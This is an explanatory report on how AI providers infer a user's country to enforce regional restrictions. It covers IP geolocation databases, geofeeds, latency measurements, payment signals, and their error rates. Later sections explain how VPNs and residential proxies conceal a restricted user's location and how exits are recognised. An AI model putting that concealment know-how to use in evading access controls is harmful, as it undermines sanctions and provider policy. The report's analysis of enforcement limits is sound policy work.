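# Enforcing country restrictions on frontier AI models: IP addresses, payment cards, device location and their limits

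## What a country restriction requires a provider to know

Country restrictions on frontier AI models bar people and companies connected with certain countries from using the most capable AI systems. Providers, the companies that run these models and sell access to them, write many of the restrictions into their terms of service. Governments add others through sanctions and export controls. Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell over the internet to customers they never meet, so to apply any of these rules they have to infer a customer's country from evidence such as IP addresses and payment cards.

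When a customer's software sends a question to a model through the provider's API, the interface that lets software use the model, the provider receives an IP address and an account key, both of which bear on location. The IP address is the number to which the provider's servers must send the answer. The account key is a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The provider can use the key to look up what it already has on file, which includes a billing record with a card and an address, and sometimes a phone number given at sign-up. If the person uses an app or a website instead, the provider may also receive device data, such as the time zone, the language setting and, with the user's permission, the phone's own estimate of its position.

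IP addresses, account keys, card numbers and time zones do not verify where a user is. An IP address identifies a point on a network, and the provider has to look up its country in a database, a step called IP geolocation. For an API request, the address often belongs to a rented server in a data centre, which can be in a different country from the programmer. An account key works from anywhere. The first six to eight digits of a card number, called the bank identification number (BIN), identify the bank that issued the card and that bank's country, which may not be the country the user is in. Users can change their time zone setting.

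Providers still rely on these traces. Anthropic's help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* limits Claude.ai, the company's chat site, to people "physically located" in a supported place and also requires a phone number from one. In 2025, Anthropic's support site told customers to make sure that a card's billing address matched the card's country of origin. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, using the service from an unsupported country "may" lead to a block, while paying with a method from outside the supported list "will".

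### Four facts behind the word "country"

A country restriction can depend on where the user currently is, where the user lives, the user's nationality, or who owns the user's employer. These can involve different countries for the same person. For example, a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and works for a subsidiary of a Beijing firm might be spending the week in Germany. An IP lookup could correctly return Germany and a card check could correctly return Singapore, but neither would establish the user's nationality or who owns the employer.

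| What the rule is about | Signals that bear on it | What the signals leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is now | IP address; device position and time zone | The address may belong to a server in another country, and the user can change device settings |
| Where the user lives | Billing address, BIN, phone number | People move abroad and keep their old cards and numbers |
| What nationality the user holds | Passport or national identity card | An ordinary request carries nothing on this point |
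| Who owns the company | Company registers, ownership records | An ordinary request carries nothing here either |

Anthropic's current rule combines the first fact with the last. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the company excludes people physically located in an unsupported region, companies registered in one (and their employees, wherever they work), and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. The rule therefore bars the traveller in Germany, even though every location signal correctly points to a permitted country.

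Nationality is not part of that rule, so a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand and works for a New Zealand firm should qualify. Yet Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported that in October 2026 users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them after they proved their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the cause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected reports from holders of Chinese passports, some of whom lost their accounts after the check while others kept them. The passport may have served as a clue to something else, such as an employer or an earlier login from a barred country, but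 outsiders cannot tell.

Residence is also easily confused with location. EconoTimes wrote that Anthropic's policy depends on "user location" and, in the next paragraph, that it makes "residence" relevant. The two are the same for most customers but differ for a student abroad or a contractor on a three-month posting. The provider then has to decide whether to rely on the payment card or the IP address.

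### Who writes the rules, and for what reasons

Day to day, a provider relies mostly on its own terms to restrict access by country. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern the API, incorporate the company's list of supported regions and bind both the customer and the customer's own users. If a firm builds an app on the API, its users' questions normally reach Anthropic through the firm's server, so Anthropic sees the server's IP address rather than the user's. The terms deal with this partly by shifting the duty to the customer, which must not provide access to people or countries where US or other applicable law forbids it, and must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity. Anthropic may suspend access when it "reasonably believes or determines" that a customer or one of the customer's users is breaking the regional policy, so it does not need to prove where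 anyone is. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individuals, likewise permit use only in line with the list of supported regions and forbid any use that breaks export laws.

Two bodies of law underlie the provider's terms. Sanctions forbid dealings with named people and organisations, and sometimes with nearly everyone in a territory. Export controls require a company to get a licence before sending particular goods, software or technology to particular destinations or recipients. A provider can change its own terms, but it cannot waive these laws. Governments can also act abruptly. In June 2026, a US export order led to the worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models (The Executive Brief, *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

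Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" and concentrates on the security risks. Anthropic argues that the law in countries such as China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies cannot easily refuse, wherever their offices are. In its view, such a company might use Claude to build things that end up serving a hostile military, or use Claude's answers to train a rival model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic therefore decided to restrict access based on ownership as well as location.

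How accurate a location check needs to be depends on the purpose of the restriction. A check that stopped nine in ten people would be enough to keep general use in a country low. The same check may do very little to keep out one well-funded laboratory, which has a strong incentive to be among the tenth who get through. A provider can't tell from a list of countries which of these purposes a restriction serves.

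### Which countries the three providers leave out

All three companies publish lists of the places they serve, and a country is restricted if it isn't on a company's list. OpenAI says it keeps no separate list of unsupported countries. Comparing the published lists with the 193 members of the United Nations shows which countries are missing.

Seven member states appear on none of the three lists: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Hong Kong and Macau are also absent from all three, while Taiwan is on all three. The companies' lists differ on some other countries.

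- OpenAI's API list, as of June 2026, omits only one further member, Venezuela.
- Google's list for its Gemini API, also as of June 2026, includes Venezuela but omits Afghanistan and Myanmar.
- Anthropic's list is much the shortest. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, as of April 2026, leaves out 21 members: the core seven, the three just named, and the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen.

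Meduza compared the May and November 2026 versions of Anthropic's regional policy and found that they listed the same countries, so the rule that November headlines described as a new ban on Russians was already in place in May.

A developer in Addis Ababa can thus buy API access from OpenAI and Google but not from Anthropic. All three companies are subject to the same American law, so law alone cannot explain the difference. It must partly reflect each company's judgement about risk or about which markets are worth entering. Countries have been left off such lists for mundane reasons before. Canada was under no US sanctions, yet an early list of 95 countries for Claude omitted it, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* noted.

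A country restriction may cover only part of a country or only one route to a model. OpenAI supports Ukraine "with certain exceptions", which its list does not name. They are probably Crimea, which the United States embargoed in 2014, and the Russian-held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, which it embargoed in 2022. To apply such an exception, a provider needs to locate a user within a country, which is harder than identifying the country. Google tells developers outside its listed places to try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, so developers in an unlisted place may still be able to use the model.

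### Signals built for advertising and fraud

Advertisers and fraud teams relied on these signals long before anyone sold access to a frontier model, and both can tolerate a fair number of mistakes. An advertiser uses them to show Belgian prices to people in Belgium. A fraud team at an online shop checks an order more closely when the card and the IP address are from different countries.

A provider may not be able to tolerate IP geolocation errors that an advertiser can. Suppose, for illustration, that geolocation gets the country wrong for one user in a hundred. An advertiser who buys a million views at five dollars per thousand wastes about fifty dollars. A provider that applies the same lookup to a million legitimate customers makes 10,000 mistakes. Most do no harm, because mistaking a user in Belgium for one in France changes nothing when the provider serves both countries. But if one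 mistake in ten places a customer in a restricted region, a thousand paying customers lose a tool their work may depend on. Each of these mistakes is a *false block*, in which the provider refuses or suspends someone entitled to access. The opposite mistake is a *missed user*, a barred customer whom the checks let through.

Fraud teams also get better feedback on their mistakes than AI providers do. When a shop accepts a stolen card, the real cardholder usually disputes the charge, so the shop learns over time how often its checks fail and what each failure costs. A user in a restricted country who gets past a provider's checks pays the bill and has no reason to complain. The provider hears from some of the people it wrongly blocks but from almost none of those it wrongly admits, so its records will tend to understate wrongful admissions.

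### Accident and concealment

Either mistake can happen without anyone trying to cause it. The database may list an outdated country for an IP address, or an employer may route every office's traffic through headquarters abroad. OpenAI says that a customer who has taken a device to an unsupported region and gone online there may still see an unsupported-country error after returning home. That error is clearly a false block. Refusing access during the trip would also be a false block if the rule depended on where the user lives, but not if it depended on where the user is at the time.

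A wrongful refusal can be hard to diagnose. In a forum post, *Persistent Redirect in US (Supported Region)*, a developer who reported being in the United States complained that Google kept redirecting them to its page of available regions, across several devices and networks. Two of the three possible reasons that Google's page gives for the redirect concern the user's age, so what looks like a location error may have another cause.

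A user in a restricted region can hide their location by sending traffic through a VPN, a service that carries it to a server elsewhere and forwards it from there. They can also use another kind of proxy, an intermediary that forwards traffic on someone's behalf, sometimes for only one program. Either way, the provider sees only the *exit address*, the last IP address before its own servers. If the exit is in the Netherlands, a good database will correctly place the address there, even though the user is still in the restricted region.

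Even a correct published accuracy figure for IP geolocation therefore covers only accidental errors, not concealment. Researchers can estimate the rate of accidental errors by counting mistakes in a sample of users whose locations are known, and they can expect a similar rate next month. Concealment has no such stable rate because it depends on how many people want to get in and how much effort they will spend. Better data reduces accidental errors but not concealment, because the data on the exit address was already correct.

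Measures against concealment can also block people who are not trying to hide their location. OpenAI's help centre advises customers who see a "Sorry, you have been blocked" page to check their VPN, their network location or temporary IP restrictions. Many VPN users are in supported countries and have ordinary reasons for using one, such as an employer that requires it for remote work. An engineer in Dublin on a company VPN and a user in Minsk on a commercial one may both reach the provider from a data centre in Frankfurt, and the provider cannot tell from the exit address alone which of them meant to hide.

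## How an IP address is matched to a country, and how often the match is wrong

An IP address contains no country code, unlike an international telephone number, in which +61 indicates Australia. Companies such as MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP supply databases that match addresses to countries, but they keep much of their method secret. *Where are you?* (Huston, 2025) outlines how MaxMind builds its database, based on a December 2025 workshop held by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical design.

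### Registry records

MaxMind starts from public records. Five regional registries hand out the world's IP addresses. RIPE, for example, covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, and AFRINIC covers Africa. A network operator or company receives a *prefix*, a block of neighbouring addresses that networks and databases treat as one unit. The registry records the prefix's holder and a country code. Huston points out that this code gives the country of the holder's head office, and the holder may use the addresses in another country. For most prefixes the two countries are the same, because most network operators work within one country.

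*WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) measured where 62,084 prefixes of IPv4 addresses were in use. It found that 98.2% were in use in the region that both the registry and the holder's postal address implied. For AFRINIC's prefixes the share was 92.2%. This is a lenient test for enforcing country restrictions, because it checks the region and not the country. Poland and Russia both belong to RIPE's region, so a Polish prefix in use in Moscow would pass.

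In a trial run on servers with known positions, the same researchers found a server in Ashburn, Virginia, whose prefix AFRINIC had registered to an organisation in Burkina Faso. Another prefix, belonging to Sony Interactive, was partly in Europe and partly in the United States, so no single country code could be right for all of it.

### Locations that operators publish themselves

A network operator can improve on the registry's country code by publishing a geofeed, a text file that lists the operator's prefixes and where it uses them. *A Format for Self-Published IP Geolocation Feeds* (Kline, Duleba and colleagues, 2020), which engineers usually call RFC 8805, defines the format. Each line holds a prefix and, optionally, a two-letter country code, a region and a city. One sample line, `192.0.2.128/25,PL,PL-MZ,,`, places a block of addresses in a region of Poland. The "/25" means that the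 addresses share their first 25 binary digits out of 32, so the other seven can vary and the block contains 2⁷ = 128 addresses.

*Finding and Using Geofeed Data* (Bush, Candela and colleagues, 2024) added a way to find geofeed files through a link that the operator puts in its registry record. The operator may also sign the file cryptographically. A signature would show that the file came from the holder of the addresses, but the holder could still be wrong or lie about the location. Kline and colleagues therefore let database companies treat a geofeed as "a hint only".

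Gasser and Beverly (2026), in *Geoflaw*, downloaded every geofeed they could find, once a week from August to November 2026. By the end they had more than 5,000 files covering 1.6 million prefixes. Each week between 12% and 20% of the links failed, and about one in five working links led to a file that broke the format's rules. They found no signatures. About 281,000 prefixes appeared in more than one file, and for about 1,200 of those (0.4%) the files listed different countries. The other 1.3 million prefixes appeared in only one file, so this comparison could not reveal errors in them.

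Some of the contradictions involve restricted regions. Of the prefixes that appeared in several files and that at least one file placed in Russia, 14.2% had conflicting locations. More than half of those conflicts were about the country, with Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan the most common alternatives. They came from 92 pairs of files, so one careless operator can't have caused them all. In another case, an operator's two files placed the same prefix in Singapore and in Sydney, and one of them also contained a broken line that apparently put it in Hong Kong, the only restricted region of the three.

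### What a delay can rule out

A database company can also measure. It sends a small test message, a ping, from a computer at a known place to the address in question and times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200,000 km per second, which is 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance:

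maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a computer in Frankfurt gets a reply from an address in 12 ms, the address must be within 1,200 km of Frankfurt. That rules out Moscow, about 2,000 km away, and all of China. It does not rule out the Russian city of Kaliningrad, at about 950 km, or Brest in western Belarus, at about 1,070 km. A reply in 4 ms would rule out both.

The bound is loose because real messages rarely take the shortest path. Cables follow coasts, roads and railway lines. Two networks in neighbouring towns may exchange traffic only in a third city, and every router adds a little time. A machine 300 km from Frankfurt could take 12 ms to answer. A short delay therefore shows that an address is near, but a long one reveals very little about its location. Researchers tighten the bound by repeating the ping and keeping the fastest reply, which removes most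 of the waiting time in routers but not the delay from cable detours. They also measure from many places, since a nearby starting point gives a much smaller circle. Beverly and colleagues sent three pings to each address from each of 20 points, five of them in the country where the address's holder was registered. They took the fastest reply and listed every country within its radius.

The method fails if the address does not reply. Beverly and colleagues chose IPv4 addresses with a record of replying to pings, and 27% still did not reply. The method also fails if the measuring computer is not where its owner says it is. In *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations*, Izhikevich, Du and colleagues (2024) checked RIPE Atlas, the largest volunteer network of measuring devices. In data they have since extended to April 2026, they found 731 devices, 2.4% of the total, that at some point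 recorded replies too fast for their stated location. One device listed in Germany received replies from servers in Bangkok in under 10 ms, which put it within 1,000 km of Bangkok.

The bound can fail for satellite links, because lasers between satellites send light through a vacuum, where it travels about 50% faster than in fibre. Izhikevich and colleagues therefore left devices on the Starlink satellite network out of their test. Researchers also use the bound on ordinary cable connections to identify VPN servers that are not in the country their operators advertise.

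### One location for each prefix

MaxMind combines the registry records, geofeeds and delay measurements with other evidence. Routing data can show where a whole network operates, and router names often contain airport codes that suggest where the routers are. Other firms supply bulk data on regions that MaxMind cannot cover well, and individual users and operators send in corrections. MaxMind's software weighs these sources, settles conflicts by fixed preference rules and writes a single best estimate for each block of addresses. If there is no better evidence, it uses the head-office country in the registry record.

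The lookup itself is simple. Suppose the table contains these entries, adapted from the samples in RFC 8805:

| Block | Country | Region or city |
|---|---|---|
| 192.0.2.0/25 | United States | Alabama |
| 192.0.2.5 | United States | Alabaster, Alabama |
| 192.0.2.128/25 | Poland | Mazovia |

Suppose a request arrives from 192.0.2.5. Two entries cover that address, and the software uses the more specific one, which gives Alabaster. A request from 192.0.2.200 matches only the last entry, which gives Poland. The provider's software then compares the country with the list of places the provider serves. It uses the location the database company last recorded for the block containing the user's address, and doesn't locate the individual user.

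Databases also differ in what they mean by an address's location. According to Huston, MaxMind tries to locate the person using the device, while Akamai, which delivers web content from servers near its users, tries to locate the point where traffic enters the public internet. Many French subscribers to Starlink reach the internet through stations in Germany, Italy or Britain. For a subscriber connected through Germany, the first kind of database should give France and the second Germany, and both would be correct by their own definitions. A provider that restricts access based on where the user is located needs the first kind.

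### The early tests

For years, accuracy figures came mainly from the companies that sold the databases. *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (Shavitt and Zilberman, 2010) collected claims of 97% to 99.9% accuracy at the country level, most with little or no explanation of how they were obtained. No large list of addresses with known locations existed at the time, so the study used network delays and structure to group routers that had to be in the same building or campus, then checked whether the databases agreed on each group's location. Different databases placed four routers at one Verizon site in Australia, Singapore, Afghanistan or China. One database placed 20,252 of its 20,291 entries for the American operator Qwest in Denver, where Qwest had its headquarters.

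Shavitt and Zilberman concluded in the 2011 version of their study that no database came close to its advertised accuracy for countries, as quoted in *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (Ganelin, 2019). Ganelin also reports a more favourable assessment from the same year by Poese and colleagues, who used the records of a large European internet provider as their standard. They found errors of hundreds or even thousands of kilometres in most cases, but still thought the databases could claim to be accurate about countries, though not about cities. The two studies may disagree partly because of what they tested. Shavitt and Zilberman looked mostly at routers deep inside networks, and they noted that some databases might have better information about the addresses of end users.

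Database companies have much better evidence than they did in 2010. Geofeeds had no published standard then, but they covered about 34 million IPv4 addresses by October 2023, and Gasser and Beverly counted nearly 335 million by November 2026. Shavitt and Zilberman measured from about 1,750 points in 74 countries, while RIPE Atlas had more than 14,000 active devices in 183 countries in April 2026. But addresses now change hands more often, and satellite operators serve customers whose traffic reaches the public internet in another country.

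Routers remain hard to locate. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) describes a set of addresses along internet routes whose listed locations did not fit the measured delays. The databases had the wrong country for about 30% of the addresses whose locations the researchers corrected. They placed too many in Britain, France and Germany and too few in China. The researchers had selected suspicious addresses, so the 30% is not a general error rate.

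### "Lost in the Prefix"

*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of how well databases locate the addresses that people use. It compared four databases with 37,302 observations from 175 countries, each pairing an IP address with a known physical location. About 16,000 came from RIPE Atlas devices, which are mostly on fixed lines in Europe and North America. The other 21,000 or so came from internet speed tests at 4,872 schools in 27 countries, part of a UNICEF project called Giga. These tests supplied most of the mobile connections and much of the coverage of poorer countries. The study used copies of the databases taken in late March 2026, within weeks of the observations, so outdated copies should have had little effect.

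| Database | Median error, fixed networks | Median error, mobile networks |
|---|---|---|
| IP2Location | 3 km | 186 km |
| IPinfo | 8 km | 179 km |
| MaxMind GeoLite2 | 13 km | 204 km |
| DB-IP Lite | 16 km | 207 km |

The databases differ in accuracy on fixed lines but are about equally poor on mobile networks. Nabi and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to giving each block of addresses one location. Mobile operators often put many subscribers behind a few shared addresses, and about 70% of the mobile blocks in the study covered users more than 100 km apart, so a single location cannot be close to all of them. The commercial version of IP2Location was only slightly more accurate than the free version, with a median error of 17 km against 19 km across all networks, and the two did equally badly on mobile.

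Depending on the database, errors exceeded 100 km for 9% to 20% of observations in Europe, 53% to 61% in Asia and 66% to 72% in Africa. Yet each database put fewer than 1% of observations in the wrong country. Asia had the fewest wrong-country cases of any continent because its errors, though often large, mostly stayed within one country. A provider can therefore tolerate such errors if it needs only the country, but not if it has to apply an exception to part of a country, as OpenAI does in Ukraine.

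The 1% figure describes people who are not hiding their location and who mostly have an address to themselves, because the researchers removed many of the difficult addresses first. They dropped any address that appeared at more than one RIPE Atlas device or more than one school, since it probably belonged to a VPN or to an operator that shares addresses among customers. They also kept only RIPE Atlas devices whose address had been stable for 30 days. This was reasonable for a study of database accuracy, since an address used at five schools has no single true location to compare with. The sample also consists of schools and volunteers, whereas many API requests come from rented servers.

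Participants at an Internet Architecture Board workshop estimated that geofeeds are more than 95% accurate at the country level, according to *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026). This is consistent with 99%, but the estimate was made in discussion and included in the report without verification. For honest users, the figure measured by Nabi and colleagues is the better guide.

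Even for them, wrong-country errors are clustered, which the average doesn't show. IP2Location and MaxMind each placed 167 observations from Fiji in the United States, all of them made over satellite links. Those observations are about 0.45% of the whole sample. Each database's total wrong-country rate was below 1%, so this one mistake accounts for at least about 45% of its wrong-country cases. The same mistake means that both databases got the country wrong for at least 14% of the 1,196 satellite observations.

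The Fiji error does not block anyone, since all three providers serve both countries. Nabi and colleagues counted wrong-country cases only by continent, so their figures do not show how many confused a supported place with a restricted one. Database errors alone must cause false blocks less often than they give the wrong country, and probably much less often, but nobody has measured the rate.

### Where the remaining errors come from

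Most of the wrong-country cases that Nabi and colleagues found in Europe and the Americas involved countries close to each other, such as a user in Germany whom a database placed in France. Iyengar and colleagues report that workshop participants described phones near a border whose apparent country kept switching. A paying customer in Estonia near the Russian border could be suspended if their phone appeared to be in Russia.

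With satellite links, the user and the exit can be in different countries all the time. Starlink publishes a geofeed to deal with this, but Huston observes that it seems to give the location in the customer's service contract, which doesn't change if the customer takes the dish abroad. An aircraft with Starlink keeps the same addresses for a whole flight, even one halfway around the world. Geofeed changes take days to reach the databases, so no database could track the plane across borders even if Starlink tried to report its position.

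Roaming phones pose a similar problem. A phone abroad often sends its data through its home operator, which gives it an address from the home country. A Chinese visitor in Paris can then appear to be in China, and an American visitor in Shanghai can appear to be in the United States. If the provider's rule depends on where the user currently is, the lookup will lead it to block the first visitor wrongly and miss the second, even though the database may be right about both addresses and neither visitor is trying to hide anything.

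Corporate networks can cause wrong country matches in two ways. If a Swedish manufacturer routes its Shanghai office through a gateway in Gothenburg, a lookup that correctly locates the gateway returns Sweden for staff who are in China. If each office has its own connection but the database has only the registry record, the database may place every office at the head office. One database once did much the same with Qwest's network. Qwest's addresses were still placed in the United States, but the same method puts a multinational company's foreign staff in the wrong country.

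Companies also buy and lease blocks of IPv4 addresses from one another across continents, because the registries have nearly run out. Iyengar and colleagues report that after an internet provider in Asia transfers a block to one in Europe, some databases may keep placing it in Asia for weeks or months. If the previous holder was in China, the new holder's customers in Europe could lose access to a model. They may not know whom to ask for a correction, and even internet providers have no standard way to correct every database.

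Leasing makes it harder still to tell whose location information to trust. Larus, a company that leases out addresses, publishes a geofeed with 6,747 prefixes in 114 countries. Nearly all of them come from AFRINIC's stock, but Gasser and Beverly found only two AFRINIC records that link to the file. Under Bush and colleagues' rules, a database company should ignore any geofeed entry that isn't covered by a registry record linking to the file. A company that follows this rule discards most of the Larus file and may have to fall back on a registry record that gives the holder's head office, while one that accepts the whole file relies on a leasing company for the locations of thousands of prefixes. Beverly and colleagues found that three commercial databases contained errors of the kind that out-of-region prefixes cause.

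A provider can add to these errors by using an outdated copy of a database. In 2010 MaxMind estimated that accuracy fell by about 1.5% a month, which would amount to about 17% over a year without updates. The estimate was not specific to countries, and MaxMind had a commercial interest in it because it sold updates. Iyengar and colleagues note that installing a new version on a server can still be a manual job, so two services that use the same vendor may place the same customer in different countries on the same day.

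## How VPNs and proxies change the country a provider sees

When someone uses a VPN, a provider can look up an IP address correctly and still get the user's country wrong. Suppose a person in Minsk opens an AI chat site through a VPN server in Frankfurt. The VPN software on the person's laptop encrypts each packet of data and wraps it in a second packet addressed to the server. The server unwraps the original packet, replaces the laptop's IP address with one of its own and sends the packet to the provider. The provider's reply goes to the Frankfurt server, which forwards it to Minsk.

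The provider looks up the Frankfurt address, correctly places it in Germany and lets the user in. The VPN has changed only the IP address. The account, the payment card and the laptop's clock are the same as before.

Many people use VPNs and proxies for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI provider. In *Evading the Locknet*, Batke and Edelson trace a request from a reader in China to The New York Times, which China blocks. The censor's equipment lets through packets addressed to a proxy server, which then fetches the page. Besides hiding the destination from the censor, this hides the reader's country from the newspaper. Someone in Shanghai who got a VPN years ago to watch foreign television will therefore also appear to an AI provider to be connecting from abroad, without necessarily meaning to deceive it. Some people may not know they have a proxy. Patrick Boehler, a media researcher,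 told Batke and Edelson that people who buy a ready-made streaming device "might think they just bought a box".

### What the provider sees at the exit

VPNs, residential proxies and privacy relays look quite different to a provider. VPN companies mostly rent servers in data centres. Residential proxy companies send traffic out through devices in people's homes. Apple and some other technology companies offer privacy relays, which hide a user's IP address from websites.

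| Intermediary | Who holds the exit address | Who else uses the address | Country of the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre VPN | A hosting company | Other customers of the VPN company | Chosen by the user from a list |
| Residential proxy | A home internet provider | The household | Chosen by the proxy company's customer |
| Privacy relay | A cloud or content-delivery company | Many other users of the relay | Normally the user's own |

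Apple's iCloud Private Relay, which paying iCloud customers can switch on for the Safari browser, gives users a new IP address but doesn't let them choose its country. Apple publishes the exit addresses and their locations. A provider that blocks all proxy addresses will turn these users away without learning anything about their country.

A residential proxy is the hardest of the three to recognise, because its exit address belongs to a home. The customer's request goes first to the proxy company's gateway, which passes it to a device in a house or flat. The device then opens its own connection to the destination and forwards encrypted data that it cannot read (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond RTT*). If the device is a television box in Ohio, the provider sees an ordinary Ohio address, and the family that owns the box may be using the same address to reach the same provider.

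### How large residential proxy networks are

*Resident Evil* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2019) was the first published study of residential proxy networks. Between June and November 2017, the researchers spent $2,800 on access to five services, sent 62 million requests through them to their own web server, and recorded the addresses the requests came from. They collected 6.18 million addresses in 238 countries and regions and judged 95% of them to be residential. Only 2.2% of the addresses collected appeared in public blocklists and threat feeds. The proxy companies said that device owners had joined willingly, but the researchers found many devices that had probably been compromised.

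Recent counts are much higher. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* reports 53 million distinct exits over the 55 days from 19 January to 15 March 2026. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* reports nearly 79 million addresses over 90 days, from only six services. Home internet providers reassign addresses, so one device can appear under several in three months, and neither figure should be read as a number of devices. Daily figures are a better guide to capacity. Bitsight's daily peaks for the largest services ranged from just over 1 million exits to more than 2.3 million.

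AI providers serve most of the leading countries for residential proxy exits. Over 30 days, IPinfo counted 3.66 million residential proxy addresses in Brazil, 3.44 million in the United States, 1.77 million in India, 1.46 million in Vietnam and 1.22 million in Russia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all include the first four in their lists of supported countries, but not Russia.

### Where the devices come from, and what takedowns do

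In late January 2026, Google removed internet domains belonging to IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks, and cut its pool of devices by millions, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) identifies IPIDEA as a Chinese company.

IPIDEA had recruited devices largely through app developers. SecurityWeek reported that it paid them, usually per download, to include its code in their apps. The code turned a user's device into an exit, typically without the user's knowledge. Google found that proxy companies' claims to source addresses ethically were "often incorrect or overstated". The Hacker News (2026) reported that IPIDEA's operators also controlled websites offering free VPN apps, which enrolled their users' devices as exits.

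People in restricted regions already use such proxy networks, at least for hacking. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* quotes Google as having seen more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA's exits in one week of January, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. People could easily use the same exits to reach an AI model, though Google's count doesn't show how often they do.

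On 2 July 2026 Google, the FBI and others acted against a second network, NetNut. Google (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices, many of them smart televisions and streaming boxes, and again expected to remove millions from the pool. But Google also reported that after the IPIDEA action, proxy operators that lost their own devices started buying capacity from competitors. In IPinfo's data, 46% of residential proxy addresses belonged to more than one company's pool, so a device can remain available through one company after another loses access to it. An AI provider therefore can't expect takedowns to solve its problem for long.

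Google warns that services may flag or block the households' own legitimate traffic. An AI provider could therefore wrongly block a customer who is in a permitted country, has never used a VPN and does not know that the television is the reason.

### VPN exits that are not in the advertised country

IP geolocation databases sometimes place even the VPN server itself in the wrong country, because VPN companies advertise servers in countries where they have none.

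In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) tested 2,269 servers that seven VPN companies advertised as being in 222 countries and territories. They used the delay bound, but about 90% of the servers ignored pings. So the researchers connected to each server from a computer in Frankfurt, timed messages sent through it to machines at known positions, and subtracted the travel time between Frankfurt and the server. They first timed messages to three machines on each continent to find the server's continent, then to 25 more machines on that continent. Each delay limited the server's location to a circle on the map, so the server had to be where the circles overlapped.

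The researchers called a claim credible if the overlap lay wholly inside the advertised country, false if it lay wholly outside, and uncertain if it covered that country and others. They used lists of data centres and network records to settle 353 of the uncertain cases. In the end, 989 claims were credible, 642 were uncertain and 638 were false, including 401 that had the wrong continent.

The databases mostly repeated the companies' claims. For the company with the most extravagant list, the measurements could support at most 61% of the advertised locations, even with every uncertain case counted in its favour, yet the five databases the researchers checked agreed with between 91% and 99% of them. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that VPN companies had influenced the databases, but had no hard evidence. Weinberg told Carnegie Mellon University that companies probably don't put servers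 everywhere they advertise because keeping them all at one site is cheaper.

IPinfo (2025) announced a larger test in December 2025, and *Should You Trust Your VPN Location* (Dowling, Martins and Donnini) gives the results as revised in April 2026. IPinfo connected to the advertised locations of 20 VPN companies, recorded more than 150,000 exit addresses and timed replies using its own network of over 1,200 measuring points. Seventeen of the companies had traffic leaving from a different country than advertised. IPinfo never observed an exit in 38 of the countries that at least one company advertised.

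For example, all five companies that offered a Bahamas location used servers in the United States. Those servers replied to measuring computers in Miami or New York within 0.42 milliseconds, so they were at most 42 km away, too close to be in the Bahamas. Two companies offered a Mogadishu location, but their servers were in Nice and London.

IPinfo also found about 8,000 addresses that other widely used databases placed in the wrong country. This is roughly 5% of the exits it tested, compared with under 1% in Nabi and colleagues' measurements, which excluded likely VPN addresses. The comparison is rough because IPinfo pooled the errors of several databases. IPinfo also sells a competing database and treated its own measurements as the truth. Still, a reply in under half a millisecond is strong evidence that a server is near the machine probing it, and Weinberg and colleagues had independently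 found the same pattern.

These labels can lead a provider to block users it should accept or accept users it should block. For example, the VPN company that runs the exit in Nice labels it Mogadishu, and Anthropic does not serve Somalia. If Anthropic's database copied that label, Anthropic would refuse everyone who used the exit, including a journalist in Oslo who wanted to see how websites look from Somalia. If the database relied on delay measurements, it would place the exit in France, and Anthropic would accept everyone, including a user in Mogadishu whom the wrong label would have correctly blocked. Conversely, if a server in Moscow were labelled Kazakhstan, a Moscow user would get through until someone corrected the database, and the correction would then block any customers in Kazakhstan who used the server. Better data about the server's location helps only when the user is in the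 same country as the server.

### Recognising an exit from lists and shared addresses

A provider can instead try to recognise that an address is an exit, whatever country it is in. The simplest method is to check the address against a list of known exits. Some services publish their addresses. In 2009 Chinese censors used Tor's public list of servers to block the free, volunteer-run proxy network, as Batke and Edelson recount. For commercial VPNs, a data company can subscribe and record the exits it receives, which is how IPinfo got its 150,000. Lists do much worse on residential proxies. Blocklists in 2017 contained about one in fifty of the addresses that Mi and colleagues found, and a home IP address used as an exit may be reassigned to a different household within days.

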